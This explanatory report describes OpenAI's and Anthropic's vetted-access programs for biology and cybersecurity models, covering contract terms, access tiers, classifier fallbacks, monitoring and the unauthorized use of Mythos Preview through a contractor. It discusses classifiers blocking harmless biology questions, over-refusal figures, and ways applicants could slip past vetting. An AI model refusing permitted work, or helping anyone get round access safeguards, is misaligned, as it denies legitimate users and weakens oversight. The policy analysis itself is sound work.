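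Outside evaluators usually get limited access, technical information and time, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026). The paper notes that the EU code expects "appropriate" access for third-party evaluations without making clear what that means, and proposes a set of access levels. Without an agreed definition, a developer that only lets evaluators send prompts can argue that it has complied.

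## Vetted access to biology models at OpenAI and Anthropic

A biologist who uses a model as a tool can run into the same safeguards as someone testing it for flaws. OpenAI and Anthropic run programs that vet biologists and then loosen the safeguards for them. Neither company limits this access to universities or nonprofits.

### From special access to GPT-Rosalind

OpenAI's first vetted-access program for biology, the Life Science Research Special Access Program, followed the July 2025 launch of ChatGPT's agent. OpenAI limits it to "select institutions that have service agreements" with the company, and interested customers must ask their account representative for an application. OpenAI then reviews the institution's biosafety and security controls and its planned work. Admitted institutions get more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, but the models still block anything associated with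 weaponization, and OpenAI continues to monitor for abuse.

An applicant therefore has to be a customer before OpenAI will consider its research. A university lab whose members each pay for ChatGPT with a credit card has no account representative to ask.

In April 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind, a model for life scientists. According to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research*, the company designed it to reason about biochemistry and genomics, pull together evidence and suggest hypotheses. OpenAI first gave access to selected enterprise customers in the United States, which had to be working to improve human health, doing legitimate life-science research and maintaining strong security and governance. The first customers included the drug companies Amgen and Moderna, the laboratory supplier Thermo Fisher Scientific and one nonprofit, the Allen Institute. Yunyun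 Wang, who leads OpenAI's life sciences products, said the company limited access to get as much use from the model as possible while reducing the potential for misuse.

OpenAI widened access to GPT-Rosalind in June. It also created a related program, Rosalind Biodefense, for work on defending against biological threats. Biodefense researchers have an especially strong case for looser safeguards, because they may need to ask how a pathogen could evade a vaccine or a diagnostic test.

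### The terms of Trusted Access for Biology Research

Organizations that don't need GPT-Rosalind can apply to Trusted Access for Biology Research, which loosens the safeguards on OpenAI's mainline models. The application form and the contract are public, so outsiders can see most of what OpenAI asks for.

OpenAI first requires a verifiable identity, an affiliation with an organization, and authority to apply on its behalf. The last may be the hardest for an academic to meet. A professor usually can't sign contracts for her university, and whoever signs must declare that the organization has given all required internal approvals. The university scientist who waited 18 days for his IT department to consider a free workspace would probably wait longer for these approvals.

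The research purpose must also fit the institution's mission. A cancer institute that wants to analyze tumor genes meets this requirement, but one that asks about growing a plant pathogen would have to explain why. This is an easy way to catch clumsy applicants, but it would not catch a virologist at a virology institute who lies about why she is studying a virus, because her cover story fits her employer's mission.

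Under clause 2 of the terms, the customer guarantees that its answers on the form are true. If an answer is false, or if circumstances change and the customer doesn't tell OpenAI, the customer is in material breach of both these terms and its main contract. So a lab that got access to study one disease can't switch to another project without telling OpenAI.

Clause 3 lists the approved uses, which go well beyond research in the usual sense. They include drug development, "life-sciences diligence", clinical work, quality assurance, regulatory compliance and supervised teaching, so OpenAI is evidently willing to approve most kinds of professional biology. The requirement that an institution authorize the work is more restrictive.

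The security requirements in clause 4 are more demanding. The customer has to have:

- policies on misconduct and ways to report it, such as an anonymous channel;
- basic controls against insiders who might abuse their access, such as periodic reviews of who has it, separation of duties for privileged roles, and background checks where appropriate;
- a named person in charge of responding to insider threats and overseeing use of the program.

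It must also tell OpenAI within 24 hours about any suspected misuse, unauthorized access or violation of the terms. These controls are meant to guard against a trusted employee who has a good reason to be in the laboratory, a danger that identity and affiliation checks can't address. Bruce Ivins, whom the FBI blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters, would have passed checks on identity, affiliation and purpose. A colleague with an anonymous reporting channel might have had a better chance of stopping him, but only if someone had noticed something wrong.

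Clause 5 lets OpenAI take any action it considers necessary, "in its sole discretion", to protect its services or its business. It can suspend or end access without a refund, ask for more documents, or add conditions. It can therefore cut off a lab on suspicion alone, which makes sense if the danger is an epidemic. But the clause also covers OpenAI's business interests, which may have nothing to do with biosecurity.

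In clause 6, the customer agrees to indemnify OpenAI. If someone uses the customer's login in violation of the terms and a third party sues, the customer pays the damages and legal fees. Read literally, this applies even if the login was stolen. Government bodies that cannot legally make such a promise are exempt, which probably helps many state universities in the United States. A private university or small biotech company has to accept the risk, and damages from a biological attack could far exceed what either is able to pay.

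OpenAI can change the terms by posting a new version online, and a customer that keeps using the program accepts them.

These terms shift much of the policing from OpenAI to the institution. OpenAI can demand documents at any time during the access period, but it does not promise to inspect anyone, so a careless organization could agree to the terms and then neglect them. The indemnity gives the organization a financial reason to comply, but this will influence a company with assets to lose more than a shell company set up to get access.

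### What Fable blocks and why

Anthropic took a blunter approach with Claude Fable 5. When the model launched in June 2026, its classifiers sent almost all biology queries to a weaker Opus-class model, which Anthropic calls a fallback. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported that the launch drew a swift backlash from AI researchers. The backlash was understandable, because Anthropic had promoted Fable as a tool for drug discovery.

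Anthropic explained its reasoning in August in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Its tests showed that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious user significant help that was not available elsewhere. According to R&D World, Anthropic judged that the next version, Fable 5.1, could lower the barriers for someone with basic technical training who wanted to make a biological or chemical weapon. The company judged that Fable 5.1 fell short of its higher risk category, which covers models that can replace human expertise in creating new or heavily modified threats.

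Anthropic argues that it is hard to block only the dangerous questions, because good medicine sometimes begins with dangerous material. Making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against. Captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, came from research on the components of snake venom that make blood pressure drop sharply. Anthropic adds that sophisticated attackers know this and can disguise their work as ordinary research. It cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programs, and has since pointed to scientists who reached Claude through resellers.

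The argument supports caution about users' stated purposes, but it also weakens the case for relying on a classifier. If a vaccine developer and a weapons program can ask the same question, even a perfect classifier could not tell them apart from the question alone, so the AI company has to find out who is asking. Anthropic accepted this and promised a vetted program, but biologists had to do without Fable in the meantime.

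Anthropic narrowed the block in August. It rewrote the rules the classifier learns from, asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, and retrained the classifier on new examples. Fable 5 can now help people interpret laboratory results or study for a biology exam, and it gives doctors more help with clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus. Federal funding policy therefore allows the virology lab to redesign a bird virus's surface protein on a computer, but the lab can't use Fable 5 to do it.

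### The Life Sciences Verification Program

Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program (LSVP) gives vetted life science professionals access to Claude Mythos, the less restricted version of Fable. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, Mythos 5.1 runs in the program with biology safeguards designed for professional research and development, while all other safeguards, including those on cybersecurity, stay in place. The program also covers Opus and Sonnet models, with similarly relaxed biology safeguards.

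Anthropic developed the LSVP with the US government and enrolled the first participants "in partnership" with it during the summer. The company was also coordinating with officials about admitting more organizations in the US and abroad. Anthropic has not explained whether officials can veto an applicant or what criteria they would use. After the export order in June, Anthropic had good reason to involve the government before giving anyone access to Mythos for biology.

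Anthropic announced the first participants without naming them. On September 1, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organizations, and R&D World described the LSVP as invitation-only. Anthropic said it expected to open enrollment to scientists soon.

By the release of Mythos 5.2 in November, Anthropic had opened LSVP applications to life sciences researchers, at least on paper (*Claude Mythos 5.2*). Anthropic still describes the users as "vetted organizations" and does not say how many it has accepted or whether foreign applicants are eligible. An open application form is an improvement on an invitation because labs unknown to Anthropic can at least apply.

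Participants get a model that can do useful work for biology labs. Anthropic asked Mythos 5.1 to design proteins that attach to 12 chosen targets, an early step in making many drugs, and had two outside organizations test the designs. Nearly half worked, compared with the 10–15% typical in the field. Mythos 5.1 also rewrote the software behind seven open-source biology models so that they ran up to 2.5 times as fast. This job normally takes specialist engineers weeks, and many academic labs can't afford it.

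The looser safeguards may matter more to a biologist than the choice of model. On a protein-design test that Anthropic reported in November, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1%, but the cheaper Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% with its safeguards off, above Mythos 5.1's 79.1%. If Opus keeps improving at this rate, sending a biologist's question to Opus instead of Mythos will protect against misuse only if Opus has strict safeguards. The LSVP would still be valuable to the biologist because it relaxes Opus's safeguards too.

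### Cheaper seats and restricted capabilities

Two of Anthropic's three offers to scientists make its ordinary models cheaper to use, and only the third, the LSVP, changes what a model will do.

| Offer | What it provides | Who can get it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Team plan for scientists | Ordinary seats, free or for $15 a month | Labs led by a principal investigator at an academic or nonprofit institution |
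| AI for Science | Up to $50,000 in credits per project | Any researcher whose application succeeds |
| Life Sciences Verification Program | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet with looser biology safeguards | Life science professionals and organizations that pass vetting |

A premium seat on the Team plan normally costs $100 a month, and a lab with 25 of them would save $25,500 over the 12 months of the discount. To get it, a principal investigator confirms her affiliation and briefly describes her research. Anthropic reviews most applications within five to seven business days. Companies are not eligible, but Anthropic offers them "the same capabilities at standard pricing".

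When Anthropic announced the seats, it made clear to biologists and chemists that the discount doesn't loosen any safeguards. So a chemist at a drug company who joins the LSVP can pay full price and get help with a molecule from Mythos, while a request from a university professor with a free seat and a long list of publications goes to Opus. These outcomes are consistent because Anthropic verified the professor to give her a discount, and a university web page is enough evidence for that.

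AI for Science doesn't fit this division as neatly. It gives out credits, which are a form of money, and doesn't include access to unreleased models. But Anthropic also does a biosecurity assessment of applications to check that they would not speed up harmful work. That is reasonable, since $50,000 in credits buys a lot of computation, and heavy permitted use could help a dangerous project even if each answer is harmless. Passing the assessment doesn't loosen the classifiers, so a biologist whose project Anthropic has already judged safe still has to apply to the LSVP.

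### Whether commercial status still matters

Commercial status now has little effect on who gets access to restricted capabilities. Three of the four named organizations that first got GPT-Rosalind are companies. OpenAI's terms allow product development, and Anthropic intends the LSVP for professional research and development, which is most of what scientists at drug companies do. AlphaFold 3's license, by contrast, would have excluded nearly all of these scientists.

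Drug companies are also the developers' natural partners. Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (October 2026) describes its work with six organizations on new medicines. They included Bristol Myers Squibb, several biotech companies and The Column Group, a venture capital firm, but no university. A partnership is not the same as a place in the LSVP, but it shows whose needs Anthropic hears about most directly.

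Security controls have only partly replaced commercial status as a criterion for access. Both developers still consider the applicant's institution, and OpenAI also checks the intended use. Restrictions by country were also stricter than any rule about profit. In September, an American company could join the LSVP, but a nonprofit institute in London could not, however well it secured its accounts.

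Security controls would not be enough on their own either. They show that an organization can keep outsiders and disloyal employees away from the model, but not that the organization itself has good intentions. A state weapons laboratory probably has background checks, separation of duties and a full-time official for insider threats, so on those criteria alone it would do better than most universities. The developers need the checks on identity and purpose to keep it out, but a state can set up a respectable-looking institute to pass those. Limiting access to organizations in a country whose government can investigate them gives some protection, but it also excludes honest organizations elsewhere.

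Anthropic also has a commercial interest. It has begun drug discovery, including programs for rare childhood forms of muscular dystrophy, so it now decides whether possible competitors may use its best model for biology. By default it also keeps their exchanges with Mythos for 30 days for safety monitoring, and a drug company may be reluctant to leave data on unpublished compounds on another drug developer's servers. Anthropic is developing a remedy, a system that runs automated monitoring on records in the customer's own storage. Until it is ready, Anthropic lets some customers of its cybersecurity program keep existing zero-data-retention arrangements, but it announced no such exception for the LSVP.

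Nothing suggests that Anthropic has refused a competitor or misused its records. DeepMind was open about restricting AlphaFold 3 to protect its sister company's drug business, but an outsider would find it hard to detect the same motive in a program that rejects applicants on security grounds.

### How many harmless questions get blocked

Anthropic has described its best-known figure on false blocks, an 85% reduction, in two ways. In August, it wrote that its update had reduced all biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in testing across its products. In September, it applied the figure to benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. These are different measurements, though the results could be similar if students and patients had asked most of the questions that Fable blocked. Neither measures the share of harmless requests that the classifier still blocks.

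According to the September account, if the classifier used to block 100 students who asked how vaccines work, it would now block 15. The figure changes little for a virologist, because Anthropic still intends to block her requests and would not count those blocks as mistakes. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported 85% fewer interventions for "medical or biology questions", which could easily lead a working biologist to wrongly expect far fewer blocks.

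Anthropic also loses business because of the blocks. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the blocks. This gives Anthropic a commercial reason to reduce false blocks. It also makes the company's stated concern about safety more believable, since Anthropic kept the strictest version in place for two months while customers complained.

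Outside biology, the safeguards now seem to hinder scientists little. On a benchmark of scientific computing tasks, Anthropic reports scores of 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2, and attributes the gap to tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervened. However, a general benchmark includes many tasks that no biology classifier would flag. The burden falls almost entirely on a minority of scientists, and the safeguards can interfere with most of their work.

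Anthropic's main reply is that it had to choose between blocking broadly and not releasing Fable, because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including programmers and lawyers who never ask about viruses. It also argues that blocking a legitimate request is a nuisance, while missing an attack could be catastrophic. The first argument is convincing for the June launch, but it gets weaker the longer professional biologists have to wait. The second is true, but it could justify almost any amount of blocking unless Anthropic also estimates how much medical research it is holding up.

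### Small labs, poorer countries and appeals

OpenAI's security requirements suit an organization with a compliance department. A company like Amgen already has people who review access and handle internal complaints. A biotech start-up with five scientists would have to name one of them to oversee the other four, and separating duties among so few people is nearly impossible. A small university lab is somewhat better off because the university may already have a misconduct policy and a security office, but the lab has to persuade the university to take responsibility for an AI account.

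An unaffiliated biologist can't meet OpenAI's conditions. Excluding her is easier to defend than excluding the small company, because nobody could supervise or report her. A fairer system for small labs might let a university, a hospital or a shared facility supervise several of them and answer for their conduct. OpenAI's form might allow this, since it accepts applications on behalf of an organization's proposed users, but the supervising institution would also have to accept the indemnity.

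Location is a more basic obstacle for scientists in poorer countries. Anthropic offers its discounted seats worldwide, but it limited Mythos 5.1 to US organizations, and OpenAI also started GPT-Rosalind with American customers. A hospital laboratory in Nigeria that studies Lassa fever, a dangerous viral disease common there, could get free seats if it is a nonprofit research institution, but Fable refuses to help with virology. Researchers who work where a disease is common have the most direct reason to study it, but they may be among the last to get the best tools for doing so.

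The developers have not dismissed this problem. Anthropic has said that it wants to include more domestic and international partners "as quickly as possible", and OpenAI describes its approach as conservative, putting safety first in dual-use cases. Starting with organizations that the developer can easily check is sensible. But checking a laboratory in Lagos will not get easier unless somebody pays for staff and local knowledge, and a developer has little financial reason to do that for a lab that will never be a large customer.

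Applicants also have little recourse if a developer makes a mistake. Clause 5 gives OpenAI sole discretion, which leaves a suspended lab with little to argue in court, and OpenAI's terms provide no review by anyone outside the company. Anthropic can disqualify an application for research credits in its sole discretion, and its decisions on credits are "final and binding". A mistaken refusal of credits costs a lab some money, but a mistaken suspension halfway through a drug project could delay the work by a year. Neither company has proposed an independent body to hear such complaints.

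The best argument against a full appeal is that telling a rejected applicant exactly what raised suspicion would show later applicants what to hide. But an outside reviewer could examine the reasons in confidence and overturn a bad decision. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a regulator already decides which researchers get sensitive data from online platforms. Decisions about access to biology models would need to be faster than that system allows.

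### Restricting the training data

Axios reports that more than 100 scientists from several countries have called for tighter controls on the sensitive biological data that developers use to train AI systems. A model trained without the most dangerous data should have less dangerous knowledge, so its developer might be able to give biologists access without vetting each of them.

Controls like these would probably work in tiers. Most biological data, such as the genomes of crops or the structures of human proteins, could stay open to everyone. Anyone who wanted data on how particular mutations make a virus spread more easily might have to register and explain their project. The most sensitive data might stay on a secure computer, where approved researchers could analyze it but not copy it.

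Data controls are most attractive for open-weight models, because vetting users is useless once anyone can download a model, but leaving something out of the training data still has an effect. The developers of Evo 2, an open-weight model trained on the genomes of many species, left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Other researchers later restored some of the missing ability by training the model further on viruses that infect humans. They could do this because the sequences were public. Data controls would try to restrict access to new sequences, but nobody can recall the data that is already online.

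General-purpose models such as Fable and GPT-Rosalind are a harder case because they can also learn from textbooks and papers and reason from what they know. Removing specialized datasets would not necessarily remove the ability that worries Anthropic, and it might make the models worse at designing vaccines, since vaccine developers need to know which mutations help a virus escape.

Under data controls, scientists who study dangerous viruses would still need the restricted data, and whoever held it would have to decide which of them counted as bona fide researchers. The holder could be a public database or a funding agency instead of an AI company, which would remove the developer's commercial interest from the decision. The Nigerian laboratory would have a strong claim to be heard, because some of the restricted data would come from its patients.

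## Vetted access to cybersecurity models at OpenAI and Anthropic

Security professionals often have to attack a system to learn how to defend it, so a model that refuses to help attackers also refuses many defenders. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore run vetted access programs for security professionals as well as biologists. In April 2026, OpenAI promised to admit thousands of people, while Anthropic limited its best model to a few dozen organizations. By December, an independent researcher could get more access at Anthropic than at OpenAI.

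### Forty organizations or thousands of defenders

On April 7, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not put it on general sale. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in the operating system OpenBSD had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic gave the model to 11 launch partners, among them Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and over 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software.

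Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models soon, and it wanted the owners of the most important software to fix its flaws before then. In June, it added about 150 organizations, and its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that the head start would likely be 6 to 12 months. Anthropic said it had chosen organizations on which a successful attack could be catastrophic and, in most cases, could affect more than 100 million people.

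This test measures how much damage an attacker could do through the applicant's software, so a university lab that finds flaws in other people's programs would probably fail it, however good its research record, because nobody's safety depends on the lab's own code. Anthropic planned to add "safety testers" and more open-source maintainers later, and predicted that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would eventually need such tools.

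A week after the Glasswing launch, OpenAI took a different approach. It released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses less security work and can analyze a compiled program without its source code. It also expanded Trusted Access for Cyber, which it had started in February, to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI argued that it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It preferred objective criteria such as identity checks, which it hoped to automate. OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers", according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*.

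In practice the two companies' approaches were closer than this suggests. Most of OpenAI's thousands of users in the program would get its existing models with looser safeguards, while GPT-5.4-Cyber went first to a limited group of vetted vendors, organizations and researchers. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, a blog post about OpenAI's announcement, Willison (2026) pointed out that the best tools still required an extra application form, which didn't feel very different to him from Glasswing.

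OpenAI was loosening the safeguards on a version of a model it already sold, while Anthropic was withholding a model much stronger than any it sold. Giving the wrong person access to Anthropic's model would probably have done more harm, which is a fair argument for the company's shorter list.

OpenAI's argument is strongest for small defenders such as rural hospitals, which attackers target even though few people depend on their software. Anthropic's is strongest for widely used software, because one repair to an operating system also protects the hospitals that run it. Limiting access to a short list makes sense for a few months while the owners of shared software fix it. A permanent limit is harder to defend, because hospitals also have their own systems to secure.

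### The same request at three levels of access

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) uses a published flaw in web software to illustrate what vetting changes. A user asks for a working exploit to check that a repair has succeeded. With its default safeguards, GPT-5.5 refuses or offers a safer alternative, such as a tool that checks which version is installed. For a user with trusted access, the same model writes the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on.

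When the user then asks for a test against a live website, GPT-5.5 declines even with trusted access. GPT-5.5-Cyber writes a program for attacking live targets and tests it by breaking into a local test server. OpenAI wrote that it had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive and did not intend it to be significantly more capable.

The second request doesn't show whether the user owns the website. The test is ordinary maintenance if she does, but it may well be a crime if she doesn't. OpenAI therefore has to rely on what it learned about her when it admitted her, and on monitoring afterwards.

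### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program used to offer a single level of access, to Opus and Sonnet models only. On October 6, Anthropic split the program into three tiers and added Mythos to all of them. Anthropic describes the tiers as follows.

| Tier | Main permitted work | Who can apply | Seats | Target for a decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analyzing malware, checking whether a suspected flaw is real | Organizations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
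| Red Team Access | Authorized break-in tests, writing exploits and attack tools | Organizations | 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids, research into the most severe techniques | Organizations | 25 | None |

In every tier, Anthropic bans extortion, election interference, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage and the mass destruction of data. The program loosens only the cybersecurity safeguards, so members' questions about biological viruses are subject to the same classifiers as anyone else's.

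Anthropic enforces the seat limits strictly. In the upper two tiers, an organization can add only members of the team it named in its application, and on Anthropic's developer platform every account administrator also takes up a seat. If the organization exceeds its limit on the platform, all its workspaces lose their special access until it is back under. The limit may force a large bank to choose 75 people from a much bigger security department, but it also reduces the number of people who could misuse the access or lose a login.

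Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access, the top tier, "in depth in collaboration with the US government", but doesn't explain whether officials can veto one. Applicants must show that they have permission to test critical systems and must describe what they can't do with Red Team Access.

Members of Project Glasswing move into Specialized Access, the highest level, without new approval for current models. Yet Anthropic advises that Defense Access is enough for most operators of critical infrastructure, and many Glasswing members are such operators. An organization that Anthropic invited in the spring can therefore hold Specialized Access without the justification a similar organization would have to give today. This avoids interrupting repairs but gives the organizations invited early a lasting advantage.

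Anthropic may reject an applicant even after verifying its identity. Anthropic says it considers whether the applicant's main business is defense, and whether someone could divert the access or compel the applicant to share it. It is more cautious with organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These criteria address a weakness of relying on security controls, which a state weapons laboratory could easily satisfy. But they are vague, so a company with a few police contracts can't tell in advance how much those contracts will count against it. Rejected applicants may reapply after seven days.

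### What counts as proof of security work

A penetration testing firm, which breaks into systems with the owner's permission, needs only one of four credentials to support an application for Red Team Access. It can show that it is authorized to assign numbers in CVE, the public catalog of software flaws, that it recently received credit for finding a flaw listed there, that it is a full member of an international forum of incident response teams, or that it holds a formal accreditation in security testing.

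A smaller firm with none of these can instead provide all of the following:

- a business registration at least one year old;
- public information about its testing services;
- at least two testers with certificates in offensive security;
- a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months.

A real firm of two or three people can meet these conditions, but not a shell company registered last month. The credentials for established firms are easier to meet, since a single recent CVE credit is enough. A skilled criminal could earn one by reporting a minor flaw and keeping more serious ones secret. The evidence shows that a firm exists and knows how to break into computers, which would also be true of a competent criminal firm. Anthropic also requires background checks and doesn't promise to approve everyone who has the right documents.

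An independent researcher can get only Defense Access, and only for herself. If she finds a suspicious flaw in a home router, she can use Mythos to investigate whether it is real. She can't use it to develop exploits, however many flaws she has reported before, because that counts as Red Team work. This line will be hard to apply because the most convincing proof that a flaw is real is often a working exploit. Anthropic warns that its safeguards will still block some permitted work.

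Anthropic has a reason to treat independent researchers differently from firms, because they have no employer or colleagues to supervise them. But companies run bug bounties because outsiders find flaws that employees miss, so the rule withholds the strongest tools from some of the people with the most reason to use them.

A university can apply as an organization, but the evidence Anthropic wants for Red Team Access suits it poorly. Anthropic describes what testing firms, government teams and companies' in-house teams should provide, and a university lab that studies how attacks work is none of these. If the lab applied as an in-house team, it would need evidence of the university's security program, such as an international security certificate or a paid bug bounty that has run for at least a year. Published research counts only as one way to show the team's skill. In this program, a bona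 fide researcher is mostly someone who does security work for an organization, and an academic has to fit that description.

### Internal use and work for customers

By default, members may use the program only for internal work, which means securing their own organization's code, products and infrastructure. Anthropic classifies any work members do for customers as external use, and approves each service or product separately.

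As of early December, Anthropic was accepting applications for two kinds of external use. In a managed service, a security firm's staff operate the model and give the client a finished report or repaired code. An officer of the firm has to sign off on the application, and Anthropic aims to decide within about a week. In a "constrained product", customers use a tool built on the model, such as a scanner, but can't direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic began accepting applications for these products after October, and only for defensive work with data retention switched on. It doesn't yet allow products that let customers prompt the model.

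Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access carries the greatest risk because a malicious user can try to steer the model toward an attack, while a customer who receives only a list of suggested patches has no way to ask for an exploit. The distinction is sensible, but some risk remains because a list of unrepaired flaws is also useful to an attacker. The restriction therefore works only if somebody checks that the customer owns the code.

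Anthropic counts independent bug bounty work as internal use, even though the hunter is paid and someone else owns the software. It also counts finding a flaw independently and reporting it to the software's maker, which is how many academics work. "Internal" therefore covers much work on other people's software, paid or unpaid, as long as no client has commissioned it.

If a researcher with Defense Access earns $5,000 by reporting a flaw through a retailer's public bounty program, that counts as internal use. If the retailer then hires her for a week to look for more flaws in the same website, she is working for a client and needs separate approval. If the job is a full penetration test, she can't use the access program for it, because individuals can't get Red Team Access. The retailer, website and motive are the same for the bounty and the client work. The rules probably differ because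 a bounty program publishes the owner's permission and its limits, while with a private client Anthropic has to trust the tester to check who is hiring her.

Anthropic also competes with some of the companies whose products it approves. In August it put Mythos 5 into Claude Security, its own tool for scanning code, and began working with selected partners to build the model into their products. In October, other vendors could still only register interest in offering a product. There was a safety reason to give access in this order, since Anthropic can supervise its own tool more easily than another company's, but it also gave Anthropic and its partners a commercial head start.

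Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported in June that organizations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. It said that selective access could let the two developers keep dangerous capabilities away from attackers and still make money from them. Axios did not report that either company had rejected a vendor to protect its own sales, though outsiders would find such a rejection as hard to detect here as in the biology programs.

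### OpenAI's Blue and Red tiers

OpenAI now runs Trusted Access for Cyber under the name Daybreak, with two tiers. According to OpenAI, Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as analyzing malware and checking patches, and Daybreak Red is for advanced security assessments and controlled vulnerability research. Individuals can apply only for Blue, though a few have Red access as an exception.

Blue by itself loosens the safeguards only on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and supported older models. For GPT-6 Astra and two GPT-6.1 models, a Blue user gets looser safeguards only inside an organization that OpenAI has approved for Red. The newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, require Red itself. Red organizations also get GPT-5.6 Cyber, a specialized security model, but need separate approval for its successor, GPT-6 Cyber.

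An independent researcher can therefore get looser safeguards on Anthropic's newest Mythos model, but not on OpenAI's newest models. This is nearly the reverse of April, when it was OpenAI that wanted to equip individuals. "Looser" may mean different things at the two companies, so this doesn't prove that Anthropic is now more generous overall. GPT-6 Sol with Blue access might refuse less of a researcher's work than Mythos does.

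OpenAI checks individuals' account security more thoroughly than Anthropic does. OpenAI says applicants must be at least 18, verify their identity and have a paid plan. They must also turn off password login and have a physical security key, a small device used to prove their identity when they log in. Existing members had until October 1 to comply. These rules make it much harder for a thief to take over a vetted account.

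OpenAI removed access from some individual Blue accounts after correcting a technical fault in its verification process. It apologized and told affected users to apply again, but did not guarantee that they would regain access. OpenAI's support staff can't override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. The program is also unavailable in some regions.

Organizations have to describe their security work and how they would use the models. OpenAI then considers identity, risk, intended use and "the applicant's ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". The last factor is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's promise in April to use clear, objective criteria. A firm that protects dentists' offices, for example, may be trustworthy but do little for the wider ecosystem.

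OpenAI limits Daybreak to internal use and has a separate partner program for customer-facing products. Anthropic also limits use to internal work by default. But OpenAI lets Daybreak members test systems they don't own if they have explicit permission, so it is unclear whether a penetration testing firm can use Daybreak for a client. The client has given permission, but OpenAI bans use in "customer-facing workflows", which might include the client's test. Anthropic is clearer on this point because it has a category for managed services.

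### Monitoring and zero data retention

Vetting can't detect a member who turns malicious later, so OpenAI and Anthropic want to see what members ask the models. Security teams have good reason to object. A bank that uses a model to test its own systems produces a detailed list of vulnerabilities it hasn't fixed yet, and a copy on the developer's servers gives attackers another place to steal it from.

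Anthropic requires members to accept data retention unless they already have an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models. Exempt organizations may use the program with zero data retention, but only for internal work. In September, *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that Anthropic calls its planned remedy Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. This system, which monitors records in the customer's own storage, was not yet generally available in early December.

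Approval for Daybreak doesn't include zero data retention, which OpenAI treats as a separate arrangement. An organization that has both and wants GPT-6 Cyber must also set up Private Safety Processing. OpenAI wants this system to let it detect dangerous patterns while limiting access to customers' sensitive information, according to CX Today's *OpenAI Wants Enterprises to Trust Its Frontier Models With Sensitive Customer Data*.

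Monitoring is harder when customers reach a model through another company's cloud. OpenAI warned in April that it may know less about who is using the model and why, and that limits on zero data retention would apply particularly in these cases. Anthropic's program normally requires that a person be able to review automated warnings. Amazon's Bedrock service doesn't yet support such review, so only organizations with a data retention exemption can currently use the program through it.

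### The unauthorized use of Mythos Preview

Two weeks after the Glasswing launch, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day Anthropic announced it. Bloomberg relied on an unnamed person familiar with the matter and on documents it had seen.

Anthropic confirmed only part of this. It told reporters it was investigating a claim of unauthorized access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It had found no evidence that the access affected its core systems or went beyond that vendor, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*.

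The rest comes from Bloomberg's reporting. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model* reports that the group got in partly through one member's access as a worker at an Anthropic contractor. Information that hackers had earlier taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up, also helped, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The source said that the group used the model regularly, though not for cybersecurity. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) mentions screenshots and a live demonstration as corroboration. These are good evidence that the group had access, but they can't rule out that a member tried an attack.

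Anthropic does not seem to have published the outcome of its investigation. Shortly after the story broke, VKTR noted that the company had not confirmed how the group got in, whether it had cut off the access, or whether anyone had used the model's offensive abilities. Anthropic's early statement that the problem stayed within one vendor's environment may be correct, but outsiders can't check it.

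### Suppliers who hold access

No Glasswing partner is known to have let the group in. Anthropic chose its partners for the importance of their software, but that selection process did not cover a worker at one of Anthropic's own contractors, who never had to apply to Glasswing. The Next Web reasonably calls the episode a vendor security failure as much as a failure to govern the model.

David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was "bound to happen". He estimated that thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. Meta had the same problem with LLaMA, since every additional recipient made a leak more likely. Lindner also said that China must already have got in. He offered no evidence, but the worry is reasonable because an intelligence service would have kept quiet, unlike the hobbyists who showed a reporter what they had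 done.

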